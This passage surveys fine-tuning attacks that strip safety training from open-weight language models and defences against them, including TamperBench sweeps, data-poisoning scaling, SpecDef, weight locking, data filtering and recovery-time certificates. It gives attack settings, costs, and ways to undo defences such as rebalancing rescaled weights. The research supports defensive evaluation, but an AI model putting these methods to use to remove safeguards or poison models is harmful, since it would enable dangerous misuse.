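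Hardware limits can also make the attack differ between model sizes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, keeping the rank at 64 and the batch size at 16. With eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, they could train the largest model only in separate code, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. That code adapted both the feed-forward and attention matrices, while the smaller models had adapters only on attention. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn less well, so the largest model faced a stronger kind of adapter because of the code used to train it.

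### Rank in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. They split each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If every expert has an adapter, the ranks of the adapters a token passes through add up. In its tests on a Qwen3 model of this kind, Thinking Machines therefore divided the intended rank by the number of active experts, so with eight active experts, rank 128 became rank 16 on each.

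This matches the rank applied to each token but not the adapters' total capacity. In a layer with 128 experts, the adapters have a total rank of 2,048, sixteen times what a single token uses. Each expert also processes only about a sixteenth of the tokens on average. If an attack trains on 675,000 tokens, that is about 42,000 per expert, and the adapters on rarely used experts may hardly change. A tester who compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one should report the mixture-of-experts model's total weights, which determine how much memory it needs, and its active weights, which determine the compute per token.

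### One search for every model

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same search over settings for each model instead of using the same settings for all of them. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, and the other five were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence.

Eight of the nine attacks used fine-tuning. The table gives the mean StrongREJECT score of the six that used harmful data. Three of those six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a prompt trick to each training example.

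| Attack | Training data or method | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Harmful examples with a pretext for complying | 0.84 |
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Harmful examples, training all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA | Harmful examples, training an adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful examples with a fixed phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
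| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Harmful examples with a neutral framing | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Two other attacks fine-tuned the models on extracts from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with an adapter, and still made them more harmful. The ninth attack kept the weights fixed and optimised the model's numerical inputs while it ran. It had a comparatively mild effect on models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used one published setting instead of searching for a better one.

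For each of the other attacks, they ran 40 trials per model. For each trial, they drew a learning rate, a constant or gradually falling schedule, a maximum number of steps from 16 to 1,024, one of three prompt formats and, for adapters, a rank of 8, 16, 32 or 64, with α set to twice the rank. Every trial used a dataset of 1,350 examples, a batch size of 16 and the AdamW optimiser, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

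Even without counting the learning rate, the adapter attacks had 144 possible combinations of settings, so 40 trials covered only part of the range. It is also unclear how long the runs were. One pass through the data takes 85 steps, so 1,024 steps would be about 12 passes, but the published settings also limit training to one epoch. If that limit took effect, runs with the four longest settings would all have stopped at 85 steps.

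The search software, Optuna, chose each trial using earlier results and aimed only for a high harmfulness score. Hossain and colleagues applied the 10% limit on lost ability afterwards, when they picked the best trial. The search could therefore use trials on settings that wreck the model. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A search that also measured ability would probably find stronger attacks within the limit, so the published scores are lower bounds. Raising the limit to 20% increased harmfulness most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the same limit may lower the measured strength of an attack more on some models than on others.

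Hossain and colleagues also tested two choices they had held fixed, the optimiser and the number of harmful examples. They ran 70 trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each version of an adapter attack. With 64 examples and AdamW, the best trials scored about 0.63 on StrongREJECT. Letting the search also choose SGD or AdaFactor gave no stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. Raising the number of examples to 3,000 lifted the best scores to about 0.7, with a similar loss of ability. These two figures are comparable only with each other, because the paper uses two graders for StrongREJECT. The average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct across harmful attacks was 0.85 with one grader and 0.76 with the other.

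### What the sweeps found about defences

None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. CRL, one of the five ready-made defended models, was trained to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. It helped against harmless fine-tuning data, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but left the average for harmful attacks at 0.85. TAR cut the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended one. Part of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, and TAR's MMLU-Pro score rose to 24% when a language model graded the answers.

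Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average score for harmful attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7 and 9%. MMLU-Pro offers ten choices per question, so these models did no better than guessing. A limit on further losses means little when so little capability remains, and the models' harmfulness scores, still at least 0.70, are weak evidence that they are dangerous.

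Tuning the defences helped only against weak attacks. In a second test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. Tuning Booster against this attack cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and tuning a variant of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, both defences left scores of at least 0.82, tuned or not. Such a defence might help a fine-tuning service that limits steps and screens data, but it would not help a developer who releases the weights.

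### Worse answers that look like resistance

Small models reached lower scores than large ones in TamperBench, but apparently not because their safeguards are harder to remove. Across the harmful attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. Refusal is one part of that score, and the two models refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%.

Because a refusal scores zero, dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives the average quality of an answer:

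0.76 / 0.88 = 0.86 for the smaller model

0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93 for the larger model

If the smaller model had refused only 10% of the time, its score would have risen to about 0.78. Refusals therefore account for about a quarter of the gap, and worse answers account for the rest. The attack removed the safeguard about as well at both sizes, but the smaller model was less capable to begin with.

The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after harmful attacks and its base version averaged 0.84, a gap as large as the one between the models with 0.6 and 8 billion weights. In the Llama family, by contrast, the post-trained versions scored higher than the base ones. Mixing base and post-trained models in a comparison could therefore produce a false size trend.

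Poor ability can also make a model look less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. This error is in the opposite direction to the one in TamperBench, so changing the judge could reverse an apparent size trend.

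Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing fine-tuning settings by performance on a task with checkable answers. For an attack, the equivalent is the utility constraint plus a check that the answers are coherent. The researchers measured coherence by the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model.

Another remedy is to score only the requests on which the original model behaved correctly. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct response into a wrong one, or a refusal into an answer. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a model's inability for a loss of robustness. But this filter gives the models different test sets. Before any attack, Qwen2.5-14B refused 98% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-0.5B only 56%, so the smaller model is tested on little more than half as many requests, and those are the ones it was most inclined to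 refuse.

### TamperBench's larger models

Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on two larger models.

| Attack | Model of about 8 billion weights | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the larger models are about as easy to alter as the smaller ones, but the runs do not seem to match. The larger models had 30 trials, and the harmful LoRA attacks on them used 64 examples from a different dataset. The main runs had 40 trials and 1,350 examples. Hossain and colleagues do not say that they repeated the runs on the 8-billion-weight models under the smaller budget.

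If they did not, most of the differences favour the smaller models' attackers. For example, if 2% of all settings would beat a certain score, 30 random trials would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, and 40 trials would do so with probability 55%. More data also helped in the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger models still reached similar or higher scores, which is fair evidence that size alone did not protect them. It is much weaker evidence that larger models are easier to alter, because the smaller dataset may have contained better examples and larger models write better answers.

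### Data poisoning from 1.5 to 72 billion weights

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. The team fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to criticise a politician, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

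They measured what each model learned as its score after fine-tuning minus its score before, which keeps a model that was already harmful from counting as one that learned a lot. Then they fitted

learned score = constant for the family + effect of the share of harmful data + β log N

where N is the number of weights. A positive β means that larger models learned more. After five epochs, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, with a standard error of 0.020, and 0.040 for political bias, with a standard error of 0.017. For insecure code it was 0.024, which chance could explain. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many weights gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness score.

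Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they applied a statistical correction for picking out an extreme case. Even with the correction, there was a 96% probability that the reversal was real for harmful requests. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend of larger models learning more held for all three datasets after five epochs.

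Bowen and colleagues used one recipe at every size, with rank-16 adapters, weights rounded to 4 bits, batches of 4 and a single learning rate. Using the same learning rate may make the comparison unfair. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, the best learning rate for a standard adapter halves when the width grows fourfold. A rate that suits the largest models would then be too low for the smallest, which would learn less and look more resistant. Training for five epochs, or 6,250 steps, should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

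The harmfulness score partly measures ability, so larger models may gain more because they write better harmful answers. Bowen and colleagues propose that larger models learn more from each example in general, or that their safety training is easier to undo. They suggest testing whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

Canale's newer measurements give some support to the first explanation. Canale trained rank-16 adapters to correct unwanted behaviour in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, with the same recipe at every size. The compute needed to reduce the share of answers that showed a wish for power, wealth or survival to 5% grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of weights. Since compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the number of examples needed fell as N^−0.52. The fit implies that the largest model needs about 13 times fewer examples than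 the smallest, but 11 times more compute. Larger models also needed less data for truthfulness, but the result for flattery was uncertain. These were corrections, not attacks, and Canale trained the largest model with only one random seed in the main experiment. If attacks follow the same pattern, attacking a larger model takes fewer harmful examples but more compute.

### The gap between safeguarded and altered models

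A large model could be no easier to alter than a small one and still be more dangerous afterwards. Dombrowski and colleagues try to capture this by multiplying compliance, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, by accuracy on WMDP. They measured accuracy by the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so refusals could not lower the score. The safety gap is the product after the attack minus the product before it.

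The table shows their biology results for Llama 3 models fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples. The products and gaps are calculated from their published figures. The last column gives the quality of the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, as judged by another language model.

| Weights | Compliance before and after | Accuracy after | Product after | Safety gap | Trivia quality before and after |
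|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2%, 58% | 57% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 80%, 58% |
| 3 billion | 3%, 70% | 67% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 89%, 74% |
| 8 billion | 0%, 73% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 93%, 70% |
| 70 billion | 18%, 78% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 97%, 84% |
| 405 billion | 3%, 80% | 85% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 97%, 92% |

The product after the attack rises with each increase in model size, but the gap dips at 70 billion weights because that model already answered 18% of the requests before the attack. Abliteration raised compliance to 67% at 1 billion weights, 85% at 3 billion, 98% at 8 billion and 99% at 70 billion, so almost all the increase in the product beyond 8 billion weights came from the larger model's greater knowledge.

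The gap between compliance before and after fine-tuning can also widen because larger models refuse more often to begin with, which explains much of the wider gap in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The original models complied with 43% of requests at 7 billion weights, 20% at 32 billion and 21% at 72 billion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, compliance was 98%, 95% and 92%, so the larger models did not become easier to alter. On the half-billion-weight model, the attack lowered compliance from 74% to 51%, which suggests that it damaged the model.

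The product of compliance and accuracy can exaggerate or hide differences between models. A model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the four-choice questions right by guessing, so its product would be 0.25 if it complied with every request. Compliance and accuracy are also measured on different questions, so the product overstates the danger if models answer dangerous requests less accurately than harmless ones.

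Under a utility constraint that allowed a 10% relative loss in trivia score, only the attack on the 405-billion-weight model would count as successful. The other four models lost between 13% and 28%, although their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed. A tester would then conclude that the smaller models had resisted, when a gentler attack might have removed their refusals with less damage. Dombrowski and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of steps by model, but they did not choose those settings under such a constraint.

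### A short protocol

The tester should use the same training examples, harmful test requests, judge, utility constraint and numerical precision of the weights for every model, and let adapters change the same kinds of matrix. Every model should also get the same search range, number of trials and number of random seeds. Base and post-trained models belong in separate comparisons.

In that search, the learning rate, number of steps, schedule, batch size and prompt format should be free to differ between models. The rank should be too, unless the test is about rank. If the best trial on any model lies at the edge of the range, the tester should widen the range for all of them. Lee and Lee advise finding the batch size on a small model, which can save money, but they checked this only from 7 to 13 billion weights, so a much larger model needs at least a few trials of its own. If memory is short,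 gradient accumulation can keep the same batch sizes available to every model.

Researchers should report the strongest attack that meets the utility constraint and the number of trials that failed it, since a model on which most trials fail has had a weaker test. They should report refusal rates and answer quality separately, before and after the attack. They should also state how many examples, tokens and operations the attack used, and give its compute as a fraction of pre-training compute if the developer has published enough to calculate it. A claim about a trend needs several model sizes, because two can't show whether a difference comes from scale or from something peculiar to one of the models. Canale recommends at least five, spread over a hundredfold range.

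Tuning the larger models separately is affordable. By the earlier cost estimate, one pass through 1,350 examples costs about $11 on a model with 70 billion weights, so 40 such trials would cost about $450, excluding the cost of scoring the answers.

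## Whether a minimum cost of attack can be built in or proved

Testing any number of attacks gives only an upper limit on the cost of removing a safeguard. A developer about to publish a model's weights would prefer a lower limit, a cost that no attacker can avoid. Researchers have tried to build one in by training models against simulated attackers, by reshaping the weights so that further training is slow or expensive, and by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Others have asked whether such a limit can be proved.

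### Training against a simulated attacker

A defender can simulate a fine-tuning attack during safety training, check how the attacked copy handles harmful requests, and adjust the original weights so that the next attacked copy handles them better. The protection depends on how closely the simulated attack resembles the real one.

Booster simulates a single training step. TAR simulates many, but it runs a new attack for every update to the model, so long simulated attacks quickly become too expensive. PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces, uses each simulated attack many times. Its training code first fine-tunes all the weights on harmful data for 300 steps and records the weight update δ. It then takes 1,000 steps to reduce

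½ × loss(θ + δ) + ½ × loss(θ)

where θ are the defended weights and both losses measure how badly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack has moved its weights by δ, and the second keeps it safe before any attack. PATCHER repeats the whole cycle 15 times.

In the main test, the attacker trained all 1.5 billion weights of a Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 steps, by default on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of 250 harmful requests for which a grading model marked the attacked model's answer as fully harmful. The columns differ in the source of the attacker's harmful examples.

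| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO | Hours of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 1.00 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 | 3.32 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 2.50 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 | 2.25 |

PATCHER simulated its attacks with BeaverTails examples, so the first column tests it on the kind of data it had trained against. With Toxic-DPO, most of its advantage disappears. The simulated attacks also used the same learning rate and batch size as the real one, and the protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER measured its effect on ability by how well the attacked model solved mathematics problems, and found little change. That result is useful to an honest customer who wants to fine-tune the model, but mathematics is a narrow test of general ability.

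Booster did about as well as ordinary safety training, and TAR did much worse. PATCHER's developers ran both methods and may have tuned them less carefully than their own, but TamperBench also found that both gave little protection against a full attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

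PATCHER comes with a theorem about the length of the simulated attack. The defender's updates follow an approximate gradient, because the true one would require simulating the real attack exactly. For small learning rates η, the relative error of this approximation is at most about

η × (M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train))

where T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Longer simulated attacks therefore tighten the bound. If M₋ and M₊ are equal and G is 1, the bracket is proportional to 2T_test − T_train. For a real attack of 2,000 steps, that is 3,950 with a 50-step simulation and 3,700 with a 300-step one, a difference of 6%. In the experiments, 50 steps gave no robust defence and 300 steps gave most of the achievable benefit, so the theorem gets the direction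 right without explaining the size of the gain. It also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's data and learning rate.

### Curvature and the speed of training

Simulated attacks search for resistant weights by trial. Optimisation theory suggests a more direct route, through the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is ½Lx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and L is the curvature. The gradient is Lx, so one step of gradient descent gives

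new x = x − ηLx = (1 − ηL)x

At a learning rate of η = 1/L, training reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2/L, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began, so training diverges. The stable learning rate is therefore about 1/L.

Training is slow when a model has both steep and shallow directions, because one learning rate has to serve both. If there is only a steep direction, a smaller learning rate is enough. Suppose the steepest direction has curvature L and the shallowest has curvature μ. With a learning rate of η = 1/L, each step multiplies the remaining distance along the shallow direction by 1 − μ/L. If μ = 1, cutting that distance to 1% takes 44 steps when L is 10 and about 4,600 steps when L is 1,000. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to L/μ.

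For losses of other shapes, let g be the gradient and suppose the curvature never exceeds L. One step then lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηL/2)|g|²

The guaranteed decrease in the attacker's loss from one gradient step is largest at step size η = 1/L, where it equals |g|²/(2L) for gradient g, so doubling the smoothness constant L halves it. Because this is a lower bound on progress per step, it gives only an upper bound on the number of steps required, and the attacker may need fewer.

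### SpecDef and the price of undoing it

In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss. The bound is proportional to the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring parts of the network and on how well their directions line up. Increasing a few singular values should therefore force an attacker to use a smaller learning rate.

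SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a constant α. It adds a compensating layer beside each one, so the model's outputs stay the same. If α is large enough, training is stable only at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, which are too low for many language models to learn at all.

Setting α to 10,000 made every relearning run diverge at all five learning rates, usually within the first 10 to 15 steps, on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been put through unlearning of hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity doubles. Scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than one point, even at α = 1 billion. But the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons honest users download weights.

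Attacks on refusals were harder to stop. Some runs at the lower learning rates still succeeded at α = 10,000, and every run diverged only at α = 1 million. A weak setting helped the attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, runs at α = 1,000 ended after 33 steps on average, compared with 293 on the original model. Their mean harmfulness score was 0.67, although at least one of the three diverged. Larger singular values also produce larger gradients, so an attack that stays stable moves faster.

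The same paper proves that defences of this type can offer only limited protection. Under standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, only a change to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. An attacker who knows what the defender did can then restore fast training, using resources that grow linearly with model size. If the largest singular value is M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. For example, if M is 1 million, making the model about three times as large reduces the value to 100.

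Rosati and colleagues checked this on a model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing the defence took about 4 times as many weights when the defender's constant, α, was 100,000, 6 times at 1 million and 10 times at 10 million. Raising α a hundredfold therefore increased the number of weights needed by a factor of 2.5. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, so 100 steps would take about 12 minutes. They recommend the method for preventing accidents, such as harmless fine-tuning that erodes refusals, and say it gives little protection against a capable adversary.

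### Locked weights

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by researchers at Apple, similarly criticizes locks that rescale weights, because anyone who can read the weights can spot the imbalance and correct it. Its own method, DLR-Lock, relies on the fact that training has to keep each layer's activations, or recompute them, to calculate the gradient, whereas running the model only requires them until the next layer has used them.

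DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers that has roughly the same number of weights in total. The developer trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to reproduce the original model's outputs. An attacker who fine-tunes the locked model has to store or recompute a full-width activation for every thin layer.

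The paper defines a model as locked with factor κ if the minimum cost of reaching any given performance on any task, including failed trials, is at least κ times the cost on the original model. It proves that κ grows in proportion to the model's width divided by the rank of the thin layers. This result holds only for an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning and keeps all activations in memory, and a more sophisticated attacker faces a lower cost.

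The main experiment locked Qwen3-0.6B and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text at four learning rates. The locked model never reached the original's best loss. To reach the best loss that the locked model did achieve, the original needed 4.8 times fewer tokens. Recomputing activations raises the attacker's arithmetic from 6 to 8 operations per weight and token, which gives a total factor of

4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4

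The measured running times differed by a factor of 109, but the paper treats this as an overestimate because better software would narrow the gap. A factor of 6.4 would raise the price of the $1.28 attack on a model with 8 billion weights to about $8.

The lock also makes the model somewhat less capable. Its MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and its score on an easy science test fell from 55.9% to 50.7%. Locked models also run more slowly. Locking an 8-billion-weight model made it take 22% longer to process 32,000 tokens as one text, and more than twice as long to process them as texts of 1,024 tokens.

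An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the locked ones and then fine-tune the recovered model. The paper estimates that this costs about as much as the locking did. The last stage of locking alone used 100,000 steps and about 820 million tokens, which would cost at least $150 for this small model at the chip price and speed assumed earlier. Only one attacker has to pay this, because they can publish the unlocked weights.

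### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pre-training data differs from these defences because the attacker has to teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the data for a final training phase. The other version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

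O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps, twice with all weights and twice with adapters. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not visibly drop.

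The test questions came from WMDP-Bio. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In a second test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which cost about $480 at $14.208 per chip-hour. The strongest resistance reported for filtering is therefore to an attack that used less than $500 of chip time, though finding suitable text on a filtered subject may cost far more. The result also depends on the kind of attack, since training on WMDP-Bio questions took a filtered model past 60% accuracy in about 126 steps.

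Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, prevented this. But none of their models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with passages in the prompt.

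A developer can also train a model to do badly on a dangerous subject while pre-training it on everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training set, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step to increase the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. They chose the attacker's best learning rate and schedule separately for each model, which makes this comparison stronger than most.

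| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression barely changed the largest model's loss on general text, but it raised the loss on biology questions somewhat more than filtering alone did. The advantage grows with model size, which is encouraging because defences usually have to protect models far larger than researchers can afford to pre-train. However, even the largest gap is tiny in money, since by the earlier formula 2.09 million tokens on this model cost about 50 cents and 0.10 million cost about 2 cents.

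The low figure for filtering alone also raises doubts about the measure. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short book, is too little to learn medicine from. Matching the loss on medical papers probably takes little more than learning their vocabulary and style. The suppressed models were still behind the filtered ones on medical questions when the attack ended, so recovering the knowledge would take longer than the table suggests.

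### What a certificate would promise

All these results describe attacks that somebody ran. A certificate is a proof about attacks that nobody has run. In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues define one in terms of the recovery time τ, the number of steps a stated attack needs. Let γ be something the developer can measure in the released model with weights θ, and let B be a rule that turns the measurement into a number of steps. B is a certificate for one attack A if

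B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A)

for every model in a stated class. It is a certificate for a family of attacks if the same number is no larger than the recovery time of the fastest attack in the family.

In the earlier example of a model with a single weight, the second number can be much weaker. A certificate of 22 steps is correct for the attack at a learning rate of 0.1. If the family also includes a rate of 0.5, the certificate can be at most 4 steps, and at a rate of 1 recovery takes a single step. A one-step certificate is true of any model that starts above the threshold, so only a larger number is informative.

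### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Many researchers hope that a model will be slow to recover harmful information once that information is gone. Rosati and colleagues formalize this removal with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the mutual information between the harmful dataset and the trained weights is zero if the developer never used the dataset. For unlearning, the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's activations is zero if no possible decoder can read the answers from the activations.

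They show that recovery can take just one step even if the model's output contains no information about the correct answer and the model has never seen harmful data. Let the input X be +1 or −1, the correct answer be X, and the model's output be aX, with a = 0 at the start. The output is then always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A certificate based only on the amount of information left must assign the same minimum recovery time to every model with zero information, so that minimum can't be more than one step.

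The example works because the input already contains the answer and the model only needs to connect the two. A language model trained on filtered data may be in a similar position if its general knowledge of biology covers most of what a dangerous subject requires. The proof does not show how close real models come to this, which has to be tested empirically.

Two models with zero information can even respond to fine-tuning in opposite ways. If the output is abX, both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) always give zero. Gradient descent reaches the correct answer in one step from (0, 1), but it never moves from (0, 0), because the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a. An unlearning algorithm that settles at (0, 0) therefore creates a strong barrier against plain gradient descent, while one that settles at (0, 1) creates none, although the two models are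 identical in use.

### The same output at different speeds

The product f = ab also shows how a function-preserving rescaling changes the speed of an attack. At (1, 1) and at (8, 1/8) the output is 1. Suppose the attacker wants the output y, with loss ½(ab − y)². The gradient for a is (ab − y)b and the gradient for b is (ab − y)a, so a small step changes the output by about

−η(ab − y)(a² + b²)

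The last factor is 1 + 1 = 2 at the first point and 64 + 1/64, or about 64.02, at the second. At the same learning rate, the second model's output therefore changes about 32 times faster. With y = 2 and η = 0.001, one step raises the first model's output from 1 to 1.002 and the second's from 1 to 1.064.

Retuning the learning rate removes this difference. Near the target, a² + b² is also the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, so the best rate is about 1/2 at (1, 1) and about 1/64 at (8, 1/8). If y is 1.1, one step at those rates takes the first output to 1.1025 and the second to 1.1000. Both are close to the target, so the rescaling makes no practical difference to an attacker who tunes the rate. Switching to Adam also shrinks the gap, because the output then changes in proportion to a + b, and the second model is only four times as fast.

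Rosati and colleagues confirmed the effect of retuning the learning rate with a small trainable part attached to a frozen language model. They multiplied the frozen matrix in front of it by a factor s, which left the released outputs unchanged because the trainable part started at zero. At a fixed learning rate, the median recovery time rose from 1 step at s = 1 to 306 steps at s = 0.02, and no run recovered within 500 steps at s = 0.015. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/s² reproduces every step of the original run exactly. A tester who used only one learning rate would therefore have mistaken the rescaling for a defence.

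Retuning a single learning rate fails when the rescaling affects only part of the model. Suppose two products of two weights each have to move from 1 to 1.1, and only the first pair is rescaled, to (8, 1/8). The first product now limits the learning rate to about 1/64. At that rate, the second closes 3% of its remaining gap at each step and needs 145 steps to close 99% of it, instead of one or two. SpecDef slows training in this way. An attacker who can edit the weights may still rebalance them before training or give the two products different learning rates.

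### The reanalysis of Deep Ignorance

Attention layers contain a product of this kind. Each attention head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix to set how much it attends to each token, so multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They then trained all the weights on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested the models on 100 others. The table gives the results over three seeds.

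| Model | Rescaling constant | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (none) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 (none) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model reached a training accuracy of 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights represent the model, and that filtering may give little or no resistance once tests account for this.

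The experiment shows only that the gap in update counts between these two models in this attack depends on the scale of their query and key matrices, so the gap can't serve as a certificate. It doesn't show that filtering has no effect. By the paper's own definition of a family of attacks, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. The table compares the rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model that nobody had tried to speed up, and that rescaling might also have made faster.

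The attack also used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate. Rescaling the queries and keys acts partly like choosing a better rate for them, so a search over rates might have narrowed or widened the gap. The researchers tried three rates in a similar experiment on a very small BERT model after unlearning, where a rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. But both the rescaled and unrescaled versions did best at the highest rate tried, so a wider search might have changed that result too.

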